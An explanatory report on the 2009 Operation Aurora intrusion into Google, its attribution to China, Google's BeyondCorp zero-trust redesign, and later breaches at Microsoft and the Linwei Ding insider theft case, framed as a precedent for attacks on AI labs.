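# Operation Aurora: the 2009 hack of Google as a precedent for attacks on AI labs

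## What was Operation Aurora, and how did the attackers get in?

Operation Aurora was a campaign of computer intrusions against Google and dozens of other companies that began around mid-2009. Google made it public on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*, a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. The company had detected an attack on its corporate network in mid-December. Drummond wrote that the attack came from China, that the intruders had stolen intellectual property, and that one of their main aims was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. At least twenty other large companies, in industries including finance and chemicals, had faced similar attacks. Google also said it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, even if that meant closing it.

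People who worry about the security of AI labs still cite Operation Aurora because intruders with suspected state backing copied valuable files from Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies. The same people now fear that intruders could copy model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished AI model, since these are also stored as files.

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. Companies keep it in a repository, a shared store where programmers fetch code and save their changes. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. In January 2010, Helft and Markoff (2010) wrote in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* that it remained unclear who was responsible, even though Google had pointed towards China.

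The security firm McAfee named the attack Operation Aurora two days after Google's post. Its researchers had found "aurora" in a folder name left inside the malware (malicious software) and believed it was the attackers' own name for the operation.

It is uncertain when the attacks began. The Washington Times (2010) put the first ones, on 20 to 30 high-tech firms, in the summer of 2009. Damballa (2010), a security firm that tracks the servers hackers use to control infected machines, found what looked like early tests in July 2009, though it relied on a list of malware and internet addresses that McAfee later shortened. In Computerwoche's *More than 100 companies targeted by Google hackers*, from early 2010, Alex Stamos says the code itself had been in use for at least 18 months, since 2008 or earlier. Stamos was a partner at iSEC Partners, a consultancy that investigated the attacks for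 several victims. If any of these dates is right, the attackers had months to work before Google noticed them.

### From a chat message to the company network

The attackers started with individual employees. In April 2010 the New York Times reported how they reached the first one at Google, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program* relayed the account. An employee in China received an instant message over Microsoft's chat program with a link to a malicious website, which infected the employee's computer. From there the attackers got into the computers of software developers at Google's headquarters.

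That story rests on unnamed sources close to the investigation, and a Google spokesman declined to comment on it to SC Magazine (*Cyberattackers stole Google's password system*). But it fits a common pattern across victims that Stamos (2010) describes in *"Aurora" Response Recommendations*. Many of the infected machines were in overseas offices, and the attackers seemed to prefer reaching people there through social networks and chat. An office abroad often shares an internal network with headquarters, so a computer there can be nearly as useful to an intruder as one in California.

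The link opened a malicious web page. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, code on the page used a zero-day in Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, to download and run a program that installed a remote-access tool. The tool restarted whenever the computer did and let the attackers view, create and change information on the machine.

The tool then connected to a server outside the company, disguising the traffic as an ordinary encrypted connection, and waited for instructions. Connecting outward helped the attackers because corporate defences of the time concentrated on incoming traffic. The servers were in Taiwan, Illinois and Texas, and some ran on accounts the attackers had stolen from customers of Rackspace, a company that rents out servers. The attackers also favoured domain names that they could quickly point at a different machine, which, Stamos noted,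 let them move their control servers ahead of the investigators. Every victim that Stamos's firm worked with had anti-virus software across the whole company, but it stopped neither the first infection nor what followed.

One employee's computer rarely holds much worth stealing, so the attackers had to reach other machines. They typically used login details found on the first machine to gain wider rights on the company's Windows network. Then they targeted the central server that stores staff passwords in scrambled form, and worked out the real passwords. With those, they could return through the remote-access system employees use from home and look like staff. At some companies they then took source code, and at others they sought administrators' logins or read through internal websites.

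Google called the attack "highly sophisticated", but Damballa called it a "garden variety" botnet (a network of hijacked computers under remote control) and "more amateur than average". Damballa was selling a product for detecting botnets, and it judged the campaign mainly by the malware and control servers, which were the part it could see. An intrusion can be very effective even with crude control servers. The assessment from Stamos's firm is more useful because the firm had worked with the victims. It found that none of the techniques was especially new, but that the attackers had more skill and patience than most companies could deal with.

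### The Internet Explorer flaw

Microsoft heard about the attack on 11 January, the day before Google disclosed it. Microsoft published its *Security Advisory* (2010) on 14 January and released a fix outside its normal schedule on 21 January, ten days after hearing of the attack.

Microsoft had known about the flaw for much longer, though. On the day of the fix, Bryant (2010), in *Bulletin MS10-002 Released*, acknowledged on Microsoft's security blog that someone had reported the flaw to the company privately and that Microsoft had confirmed it in early September. Microsoft had planned to release the fix in February. Threatpost's *Microsoft Knew of IE Zero-Day Flaw Since September* attributes the report to Meron Sellen and dates it to August. Microsoft had therefore known about the flaw for about three months when Google caught the attackers, but it was still a zero-day because customers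 had no fix to install.

The flaw existed in versions 6, 7 and 8 of Internet Explorer, but on 17 January Microsoft's *Further Insight into Security Advisory 979352 and the Threat Landscape* (2010) reported that every attack the company had seen worked only against version 6. McAfee found that a protection switched on by default in version 8 blocked the only known attack code. If both were right, the people infected this way were using a browser two versions out of date, and upgrading would have stopped this attack. It might not have stopped the attackers for long, because they had already found one unfixed flaw and could have looked for another.

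Internet Explorer may not have been the only way in. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 979352 Released* (2010) called it "one of the vectors". Some researchers suspected malicious documents that exploited Adobe's Acrobat Reader, a method they had seen in attacks on the Dalai Lama's computers. Adobe told Helft and Markoff that it could not confirm a link. By mid-February, Stamos was listing flaws in both Internet Explorer and Adobe Acrobat as the first step in the known attacks. For Google, the evidence is strongest for the browser.

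### Why the source code was easy to reach

Once inside, the attackers often targeted source code repositories. McAfee published a paper on this on 3 March 2010, and two of its executives presented the findings at RSA, a large security conference. According to CRN's *RSA*, George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, argued that many organisations guarded their financial systems tightly but left their intellectual property "broadly accessible" to anyone already on the network.

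Part of the reason is that programmers in several countries need to work on the same code at once, so a repository has to let in many people from many places. According to CIO, Kurtz told reporters that these systems were also poorly monitored, with little logging of who did what. A company could have trouble working out what code had been stolen.

McAfee's researchers illustrated the point with Perforce, the repository software that Google used. They found that it sent passwords unencrypted, let anonymous users create accounts, and ran with more privileges than it needed. CRN reported Kurtz as saying that such bugs gave the attackers easy access to source code in many of the Aurora intrusions. Perforce (2010) objected the next day that McAfee had examined the free trial version, which ships with its security switched off, and had not established that the flaws played any part in the attacks.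 Perforce added that its security was never designed to stop intruders who had broken into a company and could pass as legitimate users.

Perforce had a financial interest in saying so, but Stamos, who had no obvious one, gave much the same account. He told CIO that the attackers did not need to break into any repository because they had taken over engineers' computers, which already had access to the code. Stamos was more bothered by how much the attackers could get from a few machines, since most engineers had access to far more than they needed. According to a paper by a Google employee that CIO cites, 8,000 engineers at Google had access to a Perforce server holding about 600 gigabytes of data. If most of those engineers could read most of the code, an attacker could reach it by fooling just one of them.

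An intruder with this kind of access can also change code, for instance to plant a hidden way into a product that the company then ships to customers. Kurtz thought the attackers had the opportunity to do this, but *Source Code Likely Lifted in Google Attacks* (Mark, 2010) reported that investigators had found no evidence that they did.

### Which companies, and how many

Only four companies besides Google have said publicly that the campaign affected them: Adobe, Rackspace, Juniper Networks (which makes network equipment) and Akamai (which speeds up the delivery of websites).

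Even these confirmations vary in strength. Adobe announced on the same day as Google that it had learned on 2 January of a "sophisticated, coordinated attack" on itself and other companies. A spokeswoman first told the journalist Brian Krebs that this had nothing to do with Google and that the timing was a coincidence. She later said the two incidents appeared to be related, though Adobe could not be sure until it finished its investigation. The attackers seem to have wanted Rackspace's machines mainly as a base for reaching other people's. In CRN's *Rackspace Server Also Hit In Google Attack*, the company calls itself "a very small part of this situation" and says it found one compromised server and that no customer data was altered.

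The press named many more companies. *Cyber-attack part of vast spy campaign*, a Washington Post story carried by Gulf News, listed Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical, citing congressional and industry sources. Trade publications added Intel, and Morgan Stanley's name later appeared in leaked emails from a security firm. Some of these names may be wrong. A person familiar with the matter told Helft and Markoff that Yahoo did not believe it had suffered the same attack as Google.

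The total is less certain, because sources counted different things. By 12 January, with its investigation still going on, Google had identified "at least twenty" other companies. Within days the press reported a figure of 34, which was the number of hacked companies investigators identified by examining the single control server used in the Google attack. Stamos wrote in February that Google had notified more than 30 others, which is consistent with that figure.

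Investigators then found another 68 control servers, and Computerwoche quoted Stamos as saying that the total was "easily over 100 companies", an extrapolation from the number of servers. Stamos was more careful in his report, where he wrote that over a hundred companies "may have been targeted" and that it was difficult to tell how closely those attackers were related to the ones who attacked Google.

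The count fell again at the end of March. Claburn (2010), in *Google*, reported that McAfee had withdrawn some of the files and internet addresses it had first tied to Aurora. They belonged to a separate, cruder operation against Vietnamese computer users, including critics of bauxite mining in Vietnam. Ollmann, in *Remember Aurora–and Other Botnets*, reported that McAfee told him this left one family of malware and about two dozen companies, with four or five dozen infected computers among them. Ollmann, Damballa's head of research, was plainly annoyed, since his firm and others had spent weeks building on the first definition. Damballa's finding of infected systems in more than 22 countries relied on that definition. McAfee kept to the smaller figure, and Alperovitch, in McAfee's 2011 paper *Revealed*, refers to Google and "two dozen other companies".

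The best-supported estimate for the campaign that hit Google is between two and three dozen companies. The figure of 100 or more may well be right for the wider set of break-ins that investigators were uncovering that winter, but nobody showed publicly that the same people were behind them all.

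## What did the attackers take, and who sent them?

Most of the targeted companies never acknowledged an attack, so nearly everything public about what the attackers took concerns Google. Google gave few details, confirming that it had lost "intellectual property" and that the intruders had seen a little information about two Gmail accounts. Reporters citing unnamed sources said the attackers had also accessed the code of Google's password system and a database of US surveillance orders.

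### Activists' email

In January 2010, Google said that the intruders in its corporate network appeared to have reached two Gmail accounts. They saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any emails. Google therefore believed that they had failed in one of their main aims, which was to read activists' email.

During the same investigation, Google also found that outsiders had routinely been getting into the accounts of dozens of Gmail users in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. Google described this as "independent of the attack". The outsiders had got in without breaching Google, most likely by tricking the users into giving up their passwords (phishing) or by putting malware on their computers.

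The activists who came forward that week seem to be among those dozens. *Accounts invaded, computers infected* (Branigan, 2010) reported on several of them for the Guardian. The artist Ai Weiwei had angered the authorities by organising volunteers to list the children killed when schools collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. He said he had noticed two months earlier that someone was forwarding all the mail from that project's Gmail account. Teng Biao, a human rights lawyer, found that his emails were also going to another address. Both men suspected the security services, though Teng said he had no evidence of who did it.

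The Financial Times reported that attackers had read and copied the contents of two accounts used by Ai. Unless Google was wrong about what its intruders read, these were among the dozens of other accounts and were not the two Google described. Google said the intruders in those two had read no messages, but forwarding gives an intruder the full text of every message.

The best-documented case is that of Tenzin Seldon, a Stanford student and Tibetan activist, because Google examined her laptop. Google told her that someone had entered her account but that it had found no malware on the laptop, and it confirmed her story to Helft and Markoff. The intruder most likely used a stolen password.

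Later accounts often merge the two findings. *Cables discuss vast hacking by a China that fears the web*, a December 2010 New York Times story carried by NDTV, says the attack on Google's own servers yielded "Chinese dissidents' e-mail accounts". According to Google, the attackers got almost no email by breaking into its servers, and someone separately obtained a great deal of it through ordinary phishing.

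### Source code

Google did not specify in its post which intellectual property the attackers had stolen. Three months later, Markoff (2010) reported in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* that it included the code of a program called Gaia. Gaia checked the passwords of millions of people and let them use nearly all of Google's web services after signing in once. Markoff's source was one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation.

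According to this person, the theft took less than two days in December. The attackers seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers, and may have found them in an internal directory that described each employee's work. They copied the code to machines at Rackspace. Nobody knows where the code went after that. The attackers do not appear to have taken any users' passwords.

Google declined to comment, saying its January statement had dealt with the matter. Fox News' *China hackers gained access to key Google code* gives a similar account, also from one unnamed person. That person added that the attackers had breached a larger repository holding the code for Google's online applications. Both reports may rely on the same person, so the second adds only a little support.

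Claims that the attackers took Google's search engine are less well supported. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack*, from 2013, says Google announced the theft of its search code, but Google's post doesn't mention search code. The Washington Times reported only that investigators suspected China of wanting Google's search technology for Baidu, Google's Chinese rival.

There is no public evidence that the attackers altered any of Google's code. Experts told Markoff that the attackers might have meant to plant a back door (a hidden way in) in Gaia and let Google install it in its own data centres, but that this would have been remarkably difficult, especially once Google knew about the theft. The Washington Times said the wider campaign had probably left undetectable software on company networks, but gave no example. Many repositories had poor logging, so it is hard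 to rule out either possibility completely.

Attackers can benefit from code without changing it, because reading it helps them find flaws. Kurtz of McAfee told Markoff that a repository of unfixed bugs was "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow". *The Elderwood Project*, a 2012 report by O'Gorman and McDonald for the security firm Symantec, attributed eight zero-days over about three years to a group that they believed had attacked Google. They thought the group had probably either obtained the source code of some widely used programs or reverse-engineered them. Five of the eight flaws were in Flash Player, made by Adobe, a confirmed Aurora victim. This suggests that the group may have used code stolen from Adobe, but O'Gorman and McDonald did not trace any of the flaws to such code.

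### Records of US surveillance orders

In May 2013 the Washington Post, citing unnamed current and former US officials, reported that the intruders had also reached a database Google used to process surveillance orders. Zetter (2013), summarising the story for Wired, wrote that the database held years of orders from judges around the country. Some were classified orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers the monitoring of suspected foreign agents.

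This would give the attack a counter-intelligence motive, which was to learn what the United States knew about China's spies. If a court had allowed the FBI to monitor the Gmail account of a Chinese agent in America, the order would be in Google's database, and anyone who found it would know that the FBI suspected the agent. A former official told the Post that China could then destroy evidence or get the agent out of the country. *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) relays the same official's suggestion that the aim might instead have been to mislead American intelligence. China could have done this by planting false information in accounts it knew were being monitored.

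Google declined to comment on this story as well, and the Post's sources did not know how much the intruders had learned. The Post reported that Google had told the FBI about the breach of the database but refused to let an FBI agent investigate at its headquarters. Zetter recalled that rumours about the database had circulated at the time of the attack. Google's own post described access to a creation date and subject lines, but not message text. That would fit the rumours, since it looks more like a record prepared for investigators than what someone sees after logging in to an account, though this is a guess.

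A second apparent source, Dave Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, later backed away from his claim. *'Aurora' Cyber Attackers Were Really Running Counter-Intelligence* (Corbin, 2013) reports that he told a conference in April 2013 that the same attackers had targeted Microsoft to find out which accounts were under wiretap orders. In SC Magazine's *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, he says he was not citing any Microsoft findings and had only read that the attackers got in through a "backdoor access system" that Google had built to comply with search warrants.

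The security expert Bruce Schneier had described the attack in almost the same words in 2010, as quoted by Schwartz. Aucsmith was probably repeating Schneier's account, so his remarks add nothing to the Post's story. Schneier's version also conflicts with reports that the attackers got in through a chat message, though they could have reached the warrant system once they were inside. The Post's story is plausible, and the officials may well have been in a position to know, but it depends on one newspaper's unnamed sources.

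### Who was behind it

Google traced the attack to China but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it, although people at Google's headquarters had little doubt that it had, according to The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010). Google's engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that the attackers were using and worked with US agencies to gather strong evidence that the people in charge were on the Chinese mainland. The engineers doubted that anyone but a government could run such a broad and well-organised operation, but they conceded that they could not prove it. James Lewis, a security specialist in Washington, thought China had been caught "with its hand in the cookie jar" but that the evidence would not hold up in court.

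Researchers found clues in the malware that suggest its programmers read Chinese, but these clues can't show who was paying them. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Evidence from Google attacks points to China* (2010), Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks says the malware contained an algorithm from a Chinese technical paper. HBGary, another security firm, concluded that the code came from Chinese-language programmers but could not connect it to any particular government body.

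In February 2010 the New York Times reported that investigators had traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese schools, Shanghai Jiaotong University and Lanxiang Vocational School. In the Deccan Herald's version of the article, several anonymous people with knowledge of the inquiry said evidence from a US military contractor pointed to a computer science class at Lanxiang taught by a Ukrainian professor. The reporters warned that the attackers might not be working for the Chinese government, or might not even be Chinese.

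Both schools denied involvement. A Jiaotong spokesperson said the story was based "simply on an IP address" (a computer's address on the internet), which did not show where the hackers were, according to Reuters' *Chinese schools deny link to Google attack* (2010). This was a fair point, since attackers often work through other people's computers, and these attackers had done so in Taiwan and Texas. Lanxiang's Communist Party chief told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the school had no military ties and had never employed a Ukrainian or any other foreign staff, as CCTV (2010) reported. He also said the students were on their winter holiday, but that has little bearing on an attack in December.

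In March, an unnamed Obama administration official went further, telling The Washington Times that the government could link the attack to Chinese government organs "with some confidence". The official would not explain how, to avoid making future attacks harder to identify. That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders without evidence they can check.

In 2012, Symantec's researchers looked for the same attackers in later intrusions. They called the group Elderwood, after a name in its code. Its targets included human rights organisations and suppliers to defence companies, and it had put malicious code on the website of Amnesty International Hong Kong. Much of the researchers' evidence links the 2012 attacks to one another through shared control servers and reused components. The evidence linking them to the attack on Google is weaker, though one of the 2012 programs disguised its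 code in the same way as Hydraq, the malware used against Google.

Alex Cox, a researcher at the security firm RSA, told SecurityWeek that he did not accept the connection. RSA had tracked the same 2012 attacks, and its researchers thought both sets of attackers could have used tools that were easy to find online. Cox also thought there was too little proof that China was behind Elderwood. Symantec had not named a country either. O'Gorman and McDonald concluded only that the group had to be a large criminal organisation, a state, or attackers with a state's support.

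The most specific account of who the attackers were came much later, in Literary Hub's *Unmasking the hackers and cyber spies who breached Google*, an excerpt from Nicole Perlroth's 2021 book. Perlroth writes that they were a Chinese government contractor. Mandiant, the firm Google hired to investigate, had come across the group before, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) tracked it under the classified name Legion Yankee. She also writes that officials at China's Ministry of State Security increasingly gave sensitive jobs to freelance hackers at universities and internet companies, so that Beijing could deny responsibility. If that happened here, the government could have directed the attack even though the trail led to a university. Perlroth interviewed several of Google's investigators, so her account deserves some weight, but nobody outside the NSA can easily check a classified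 name.

### The embassy cable

The claim that China's top leaders ordered the attack comes from a secret cable that the US embassy in Beijing sent in early 2010 and WikiLeaks later obtained. In the redacted text, *US embassy cables* (2010), diplomats cite one "well-placed contact" who claimed that the State Council Information Office, a government body involved in internet censorship, had coordinated the attack under the direction of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The contact called the operation "one hundred percent" political and said it had nothing to do with helping Google's Chinese competitors. The diplomats noted that it was unclear whether China's president and premier knew about it beforehand.

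When the New York Times found this person, he denied making the claim, according to NDTV. He said that Li Changchun, the Politburo member in charge of propaganda, had led a campaign against Google's business in China. But he doubted that Li had directed the hacking, because stealing commercial secrets or dissidents' email was a job for security officials. The diplomats may have misunderstood him, or he may have been protecting himself once the cable was public. Either way, a single source who denies making the claim is very weak evidence for it.

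### China's response

In the Chinese government's first reply, foreign ministry spokeswoman Jiang Yu said that Chinese law prohibited hacking and that allegations of this kind would go to "competent authorities", as reported in Citizen Lab's *Google threat to leave points up China-linked cyber attacks*. By early February, officials interviewed by Xinhua had explicitly denied any state involvement, according to OpenNet Initiative's *China denies cyberattack on Google* (2010). Another foreign ministry spokesman, Qin Gang, later called the story about the two schools "totally groundless" and the accusation of government involvement "irresponsible", according to Index on Censorship (2010).

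China would presumably have denied the attack whether or not it was responsible, so its denials are weak evidence. In 2013 a Chinese embassy spokesman complained of having seen no "hard evidence or proof", and the US government had indeed withheld its best evidence. Still, the Chinese state most likely backed the attack. Google's engineers, American officials and Perlroth all reached that conclusion, though they may have relied on some of the same evidence. The evidence that the Politburo ordered the attack is much weaker.

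### The likeliest motives

The evidence is strongest for the theft of source code. Google confirmed that it had lost intellectual property, two news reports said this included the code for its login system, and the attackers often targeted source code repositories at other companies.

Spying on activists is the next best supported motive. Google said on the record that it was a main aim, and Google was well placed to see what the intruders had looked for. But the company never published its evidence, and within days of the announcement the New York Times reported that Google's investigators could not tell whether the attackers wanted commercial advantage, a place to insert spyware, dissidents' email, or all of these. The counter-intelligence motive is less certain because no one has confirmed it on the record. If the Post's sources were right, though, the surveillance orders may have been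 worth more to Beijing than anything else in Google's network. Helping Baidu is the least supported motive, since there is no public evidence that the attackers took any search code.

The attackers could easily have had several of these aims at once. Knowing how Gaia checks passwords makes it easier to get into an activist's account, or anyone else's, so they may have taken the code partly to reach email. An intelligence service would want both Google's code and the private email of Tibetan and Chinese activists, while a business rival might want the code but would have little use for the email. This is a better reason to suspect a state than anything researchers found in the malware.

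## What did Google change, and did it work?

Unlike most of the targeted companies, Google responded to the attack publicly. It named China as the origin, warned other victims and announced it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine. Drummond wrote that executives in the United States had made this decision without the knowledge of Google's staff in China, presumably to protect those staff from reprisals.

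On 22 March 2010 Google stopped filtering its search results and began redirecting google.cn visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Deccan Herald reported that it kept its researchers and advertising sales teams in China. The automatic redirect lasted about three months. According to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010), Chinese officials threatened to revoke Google's licence, and Google replaced the redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site.

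None of this made Google's network harder to break into. Google did that through BeyondCorp, a much longer and less public project that changed how its employees reach internal services.

### A network that gives insiders no special access

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares the usual corporate network to a medieval castle with thick walls and one guarded gate. Firewalls keep strangers out, but anyone who gets past them can easily reach what is inside. Employees working elsewhere connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which in effect puts their computers inside the firewall. This design helped the Aurora attackers, who needed only one infected computer in an overseas office to get in.

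BeyondCorp is a zero-trust system, which means that it checks every request and gives no one access just for being inside the company network. Ward and Beyer, who both worked at Google, advise companies to assume that an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. A computer in a Google office therefore joins an "unprivileged network", which offers little more than an internet connection. Google also put its internal applications on the public internet, behind a gateway, so employees reach them the same way from a desk, a hotel or a café.

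The gateway needs reliable information about who is requesting access and from which device. Google keeps an inventory of the computers and phones it buys and manages, and only these can open internal applications. Each device holds a certificate, a cryptographic file that identifies it. The certificate doesn't grant access by itself, but it lets Google's software look up the device's record, which includes what software the device runs and whether it has the latest security updates. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), the second paper on the system, reports that the inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day.

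A separate database lists users and their groups. It is tied to Google's personnel system, so it changes when someone joins, leaves or switches jobs. Employees log in through a single sign-on page, which checks their password and a second factor, such as a physical security key. The page then issues a token, a short-lived digital pass.

Google's software uses this information to assign a trust level to each user and device. More sensitive applications require a higher level. A laptop that has missed a minor update may lose access to some applications. One that lacks a critical update, or whose anti-virus software reports an infection, may be limited to the services needed to repair it.

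Google calls the gateway the access proxy. Every request for an internal application goes through it, and a component called the access control engine allows or refuses each one. Google can set rules that restrict a finance application to finance staff, for example, or that let more people read its list of software bugs than edit it.

Ward and Beyer illustrate all this with the tool that Google's engineers use to review code and submit changes. Suppose an engineer in a café wants to open it on a Google laptop:

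1. The laptop joins the café's wifi, without a VPN, and sends its request and certificate to the access proxy.
2. The engineer has not signed in yet, so the proxy redirects the browser to the sign-on page.
3. The engineer enters a password and a second factor, receives a token and returns to the proxy, which can now identify both the person and the laptop.
4. The access control engine checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
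5. If every check succeeds, the request goes through to the tool. If any check fails, the engine refuses it.

The engine repeats its checks on every request. If the laptop's trust level drops during the afternoon, the engineer loses access to the code.

### Would BeyondCorp have stopped Aurora?

BeyondCorp would probably not have prevented the first infection, because an employee can still click a malicious link in a chat message and no update exists for a zero-day. Stricter rules about old software might have limited the damage. The known attacks worked only against Internet Explorer 6, so if Google had required a current browser for access to anything sensitive, the infected machine would have been much less useful to the attackers.

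Google can also block devices exposed to a newly discovered flaw before its scanners can test for it. Osborn and colleagues say it once did this to devices that might have been exposed to Stagefright, a flaw in Android phones. But this works only if Google knows about the flaw, and in 2009 Microsoft had not told its customers about the one in Internet Explorer.

The attackers could also have kept control of the infected machine. Their remote-access tool connected outward to the internet, which the unprivileged network allows.

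The design does more to stop attackers moving from an office in China to developers' computers at headquarters. An infected computer on the unprivileged network has no privileged route to the rest of the company. It can send requests to the access proxy, but only with its owner's rights, and the engine would block requests for code from someone outside engineering. But the attackers could still have sent a malicious link directly to an engineer in California.

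BeyondCorp would largely have stopped the attackers from logging back in with stolen passwords, because they would also have needed a second factor and a managed device's certificate. An intruder with full control of a laptop might be able to copy its certificate, but Osborn and colleagues write that Google's software detects a certificate installed on the wrong machine and lowers the trust level.

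The biggest remaining weakness is the engineer's own computer. According to Stamos, that was how the Aurora attackers reached source code. Under BeyondCorp, an attacker who controlled that computer could still wait for the engineer to sign in and then send requests from it. The certificate would be genuine, and the engineer would already have supplied the second factor.

Google slows this kind of attack by checking more often that the user is present on devices with access to sensitive data. It also restricts machines with a reported infection, but anti-virus software had missed the Aurora malware. In Ward and Beyer's example, any engineer with the highest trust level can open the code review tool from a device with the same trust level, so one hijacked laptop could still expose a lot of code.

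### How long it took, and whether Aurora was the reason

The move took more than six years, if Google began soon after Aurora. In December 2014 Ward and Beyer described the move as "well underway", and in spring 2016 Osborn and colleagues were still describing how Google moved the remaining services and users. Google's marketing material gives only rough figures. Google's infographic *BeyondCorp* (2019) quotes an outside security chief on "6 years of building zero trust networks at Google". *A new approach to enterprise security*, a Google web page archived in January 2021, mentions "a decade of experience".

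The move to the new network was slow partly because so much of the company's work depended on the old one. Google installed software on employees' computers to find out which of their connections the new network would block. Before a computer could move, it had to go 30 days with more than 99.9% of its traffic complying with the new rules, then work for another 30 days with the software blocking the rest. During the move, Google discovered that some services it had supposedly shut down were still running.

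Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched inventory records for a tiny fraction of devices could also lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they need. But working to keep the records accurate improved security, because a larger share of Google's computers ended up with the latest updates.

Neither paper mentions Aurora. Ward and Beyer attribute the change to the growth of mobile working and cloud services, and add that "Google's experience" had shown that trusting internal networks was a mistake. Google explicitly linked the change to Aurora in May 2024, when Manfra and Snyder (2024) wrote in *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* that the attack "led us to re-architect our internal infrastructure" and to pioneer zero trust.

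That is believable, since the design addresses several of the attackers' methods, and a company may not want to dwell on a breach in a technical paper. Mobile working could easily have been a reason too. But by 2024 Google also had a commercial reason to tell the story, because Microsoft had just suffered a serious breach.

### The breach at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of government and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US Department of Homeland Security, described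 Storm-0558 as affiliated with the Chinese state.

The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft's systems used to mark login tokens as genuine, which let it forge tokens of its own. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid in 2023. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the group use it to open company and government mailboxes as well.

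The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that it had paid extra for. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. It had infected an engineer's laptop at a company that Microsoft later bought, and Microsoft then connected the laptop to its own network. Microsoft thought the two intrusions were probably related but had no direct evidence.

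The board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that other large cloud companies, including Google, had redesigned their login systems in response to Aurora. Google now records the tokens it issues in a database wherever possible, so it can reject a token it never issued. This should stop the kind of forgery that worked against Microsoft. Google also replaces its keys automatically where it can, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

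The board also linked Storm-0558 to Aurora. After Microsoft disclosed the breach, Google's threat analysts connected "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group that had attacked Google in 2009. The board added, citing a briefing from Google, that the Aurora group had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their keys. This fits Markoff's single-source report about the theft of Gaia's code.

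The review is good evidence that Microsoft's security was poor, but weaker evidence that Google's was good. The board investigated Microsoft in depth, with the company's cooperation. It relied on Google's own briefing for its account of Google's security, and Google's analysts supplied the link to Aurora. Google sells email and office software that competes with Microsoft's, and Manfra and Snyder end their post by offering US government customers "favorable pricing" on that software.

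Dmitri Alperovitch, who had named Operation Aurora while at McAfee, signed the report as the board's deputy chair. Having named the attack gave him no obvious reason to favour Google, but it may have made him more inclined than most to treat Aurora as a turning point.

### The engineer who already had access

Linwei Ding's case is a harder test of Google's security because his job gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI data centres, so he did not have to break in. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs, the chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently.

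According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The charges concerned this infrastructure and did not include the theft of model weights.

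Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network. Google monitored and logged certain data transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files to a second account on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads only around 29 December, 19 months after the first one, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China.

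In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

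On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is therefore poor evidence of Chinese state spying, but it should still worry Google. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet it went unnoticed for 19 months. A trained agent could probably do better.

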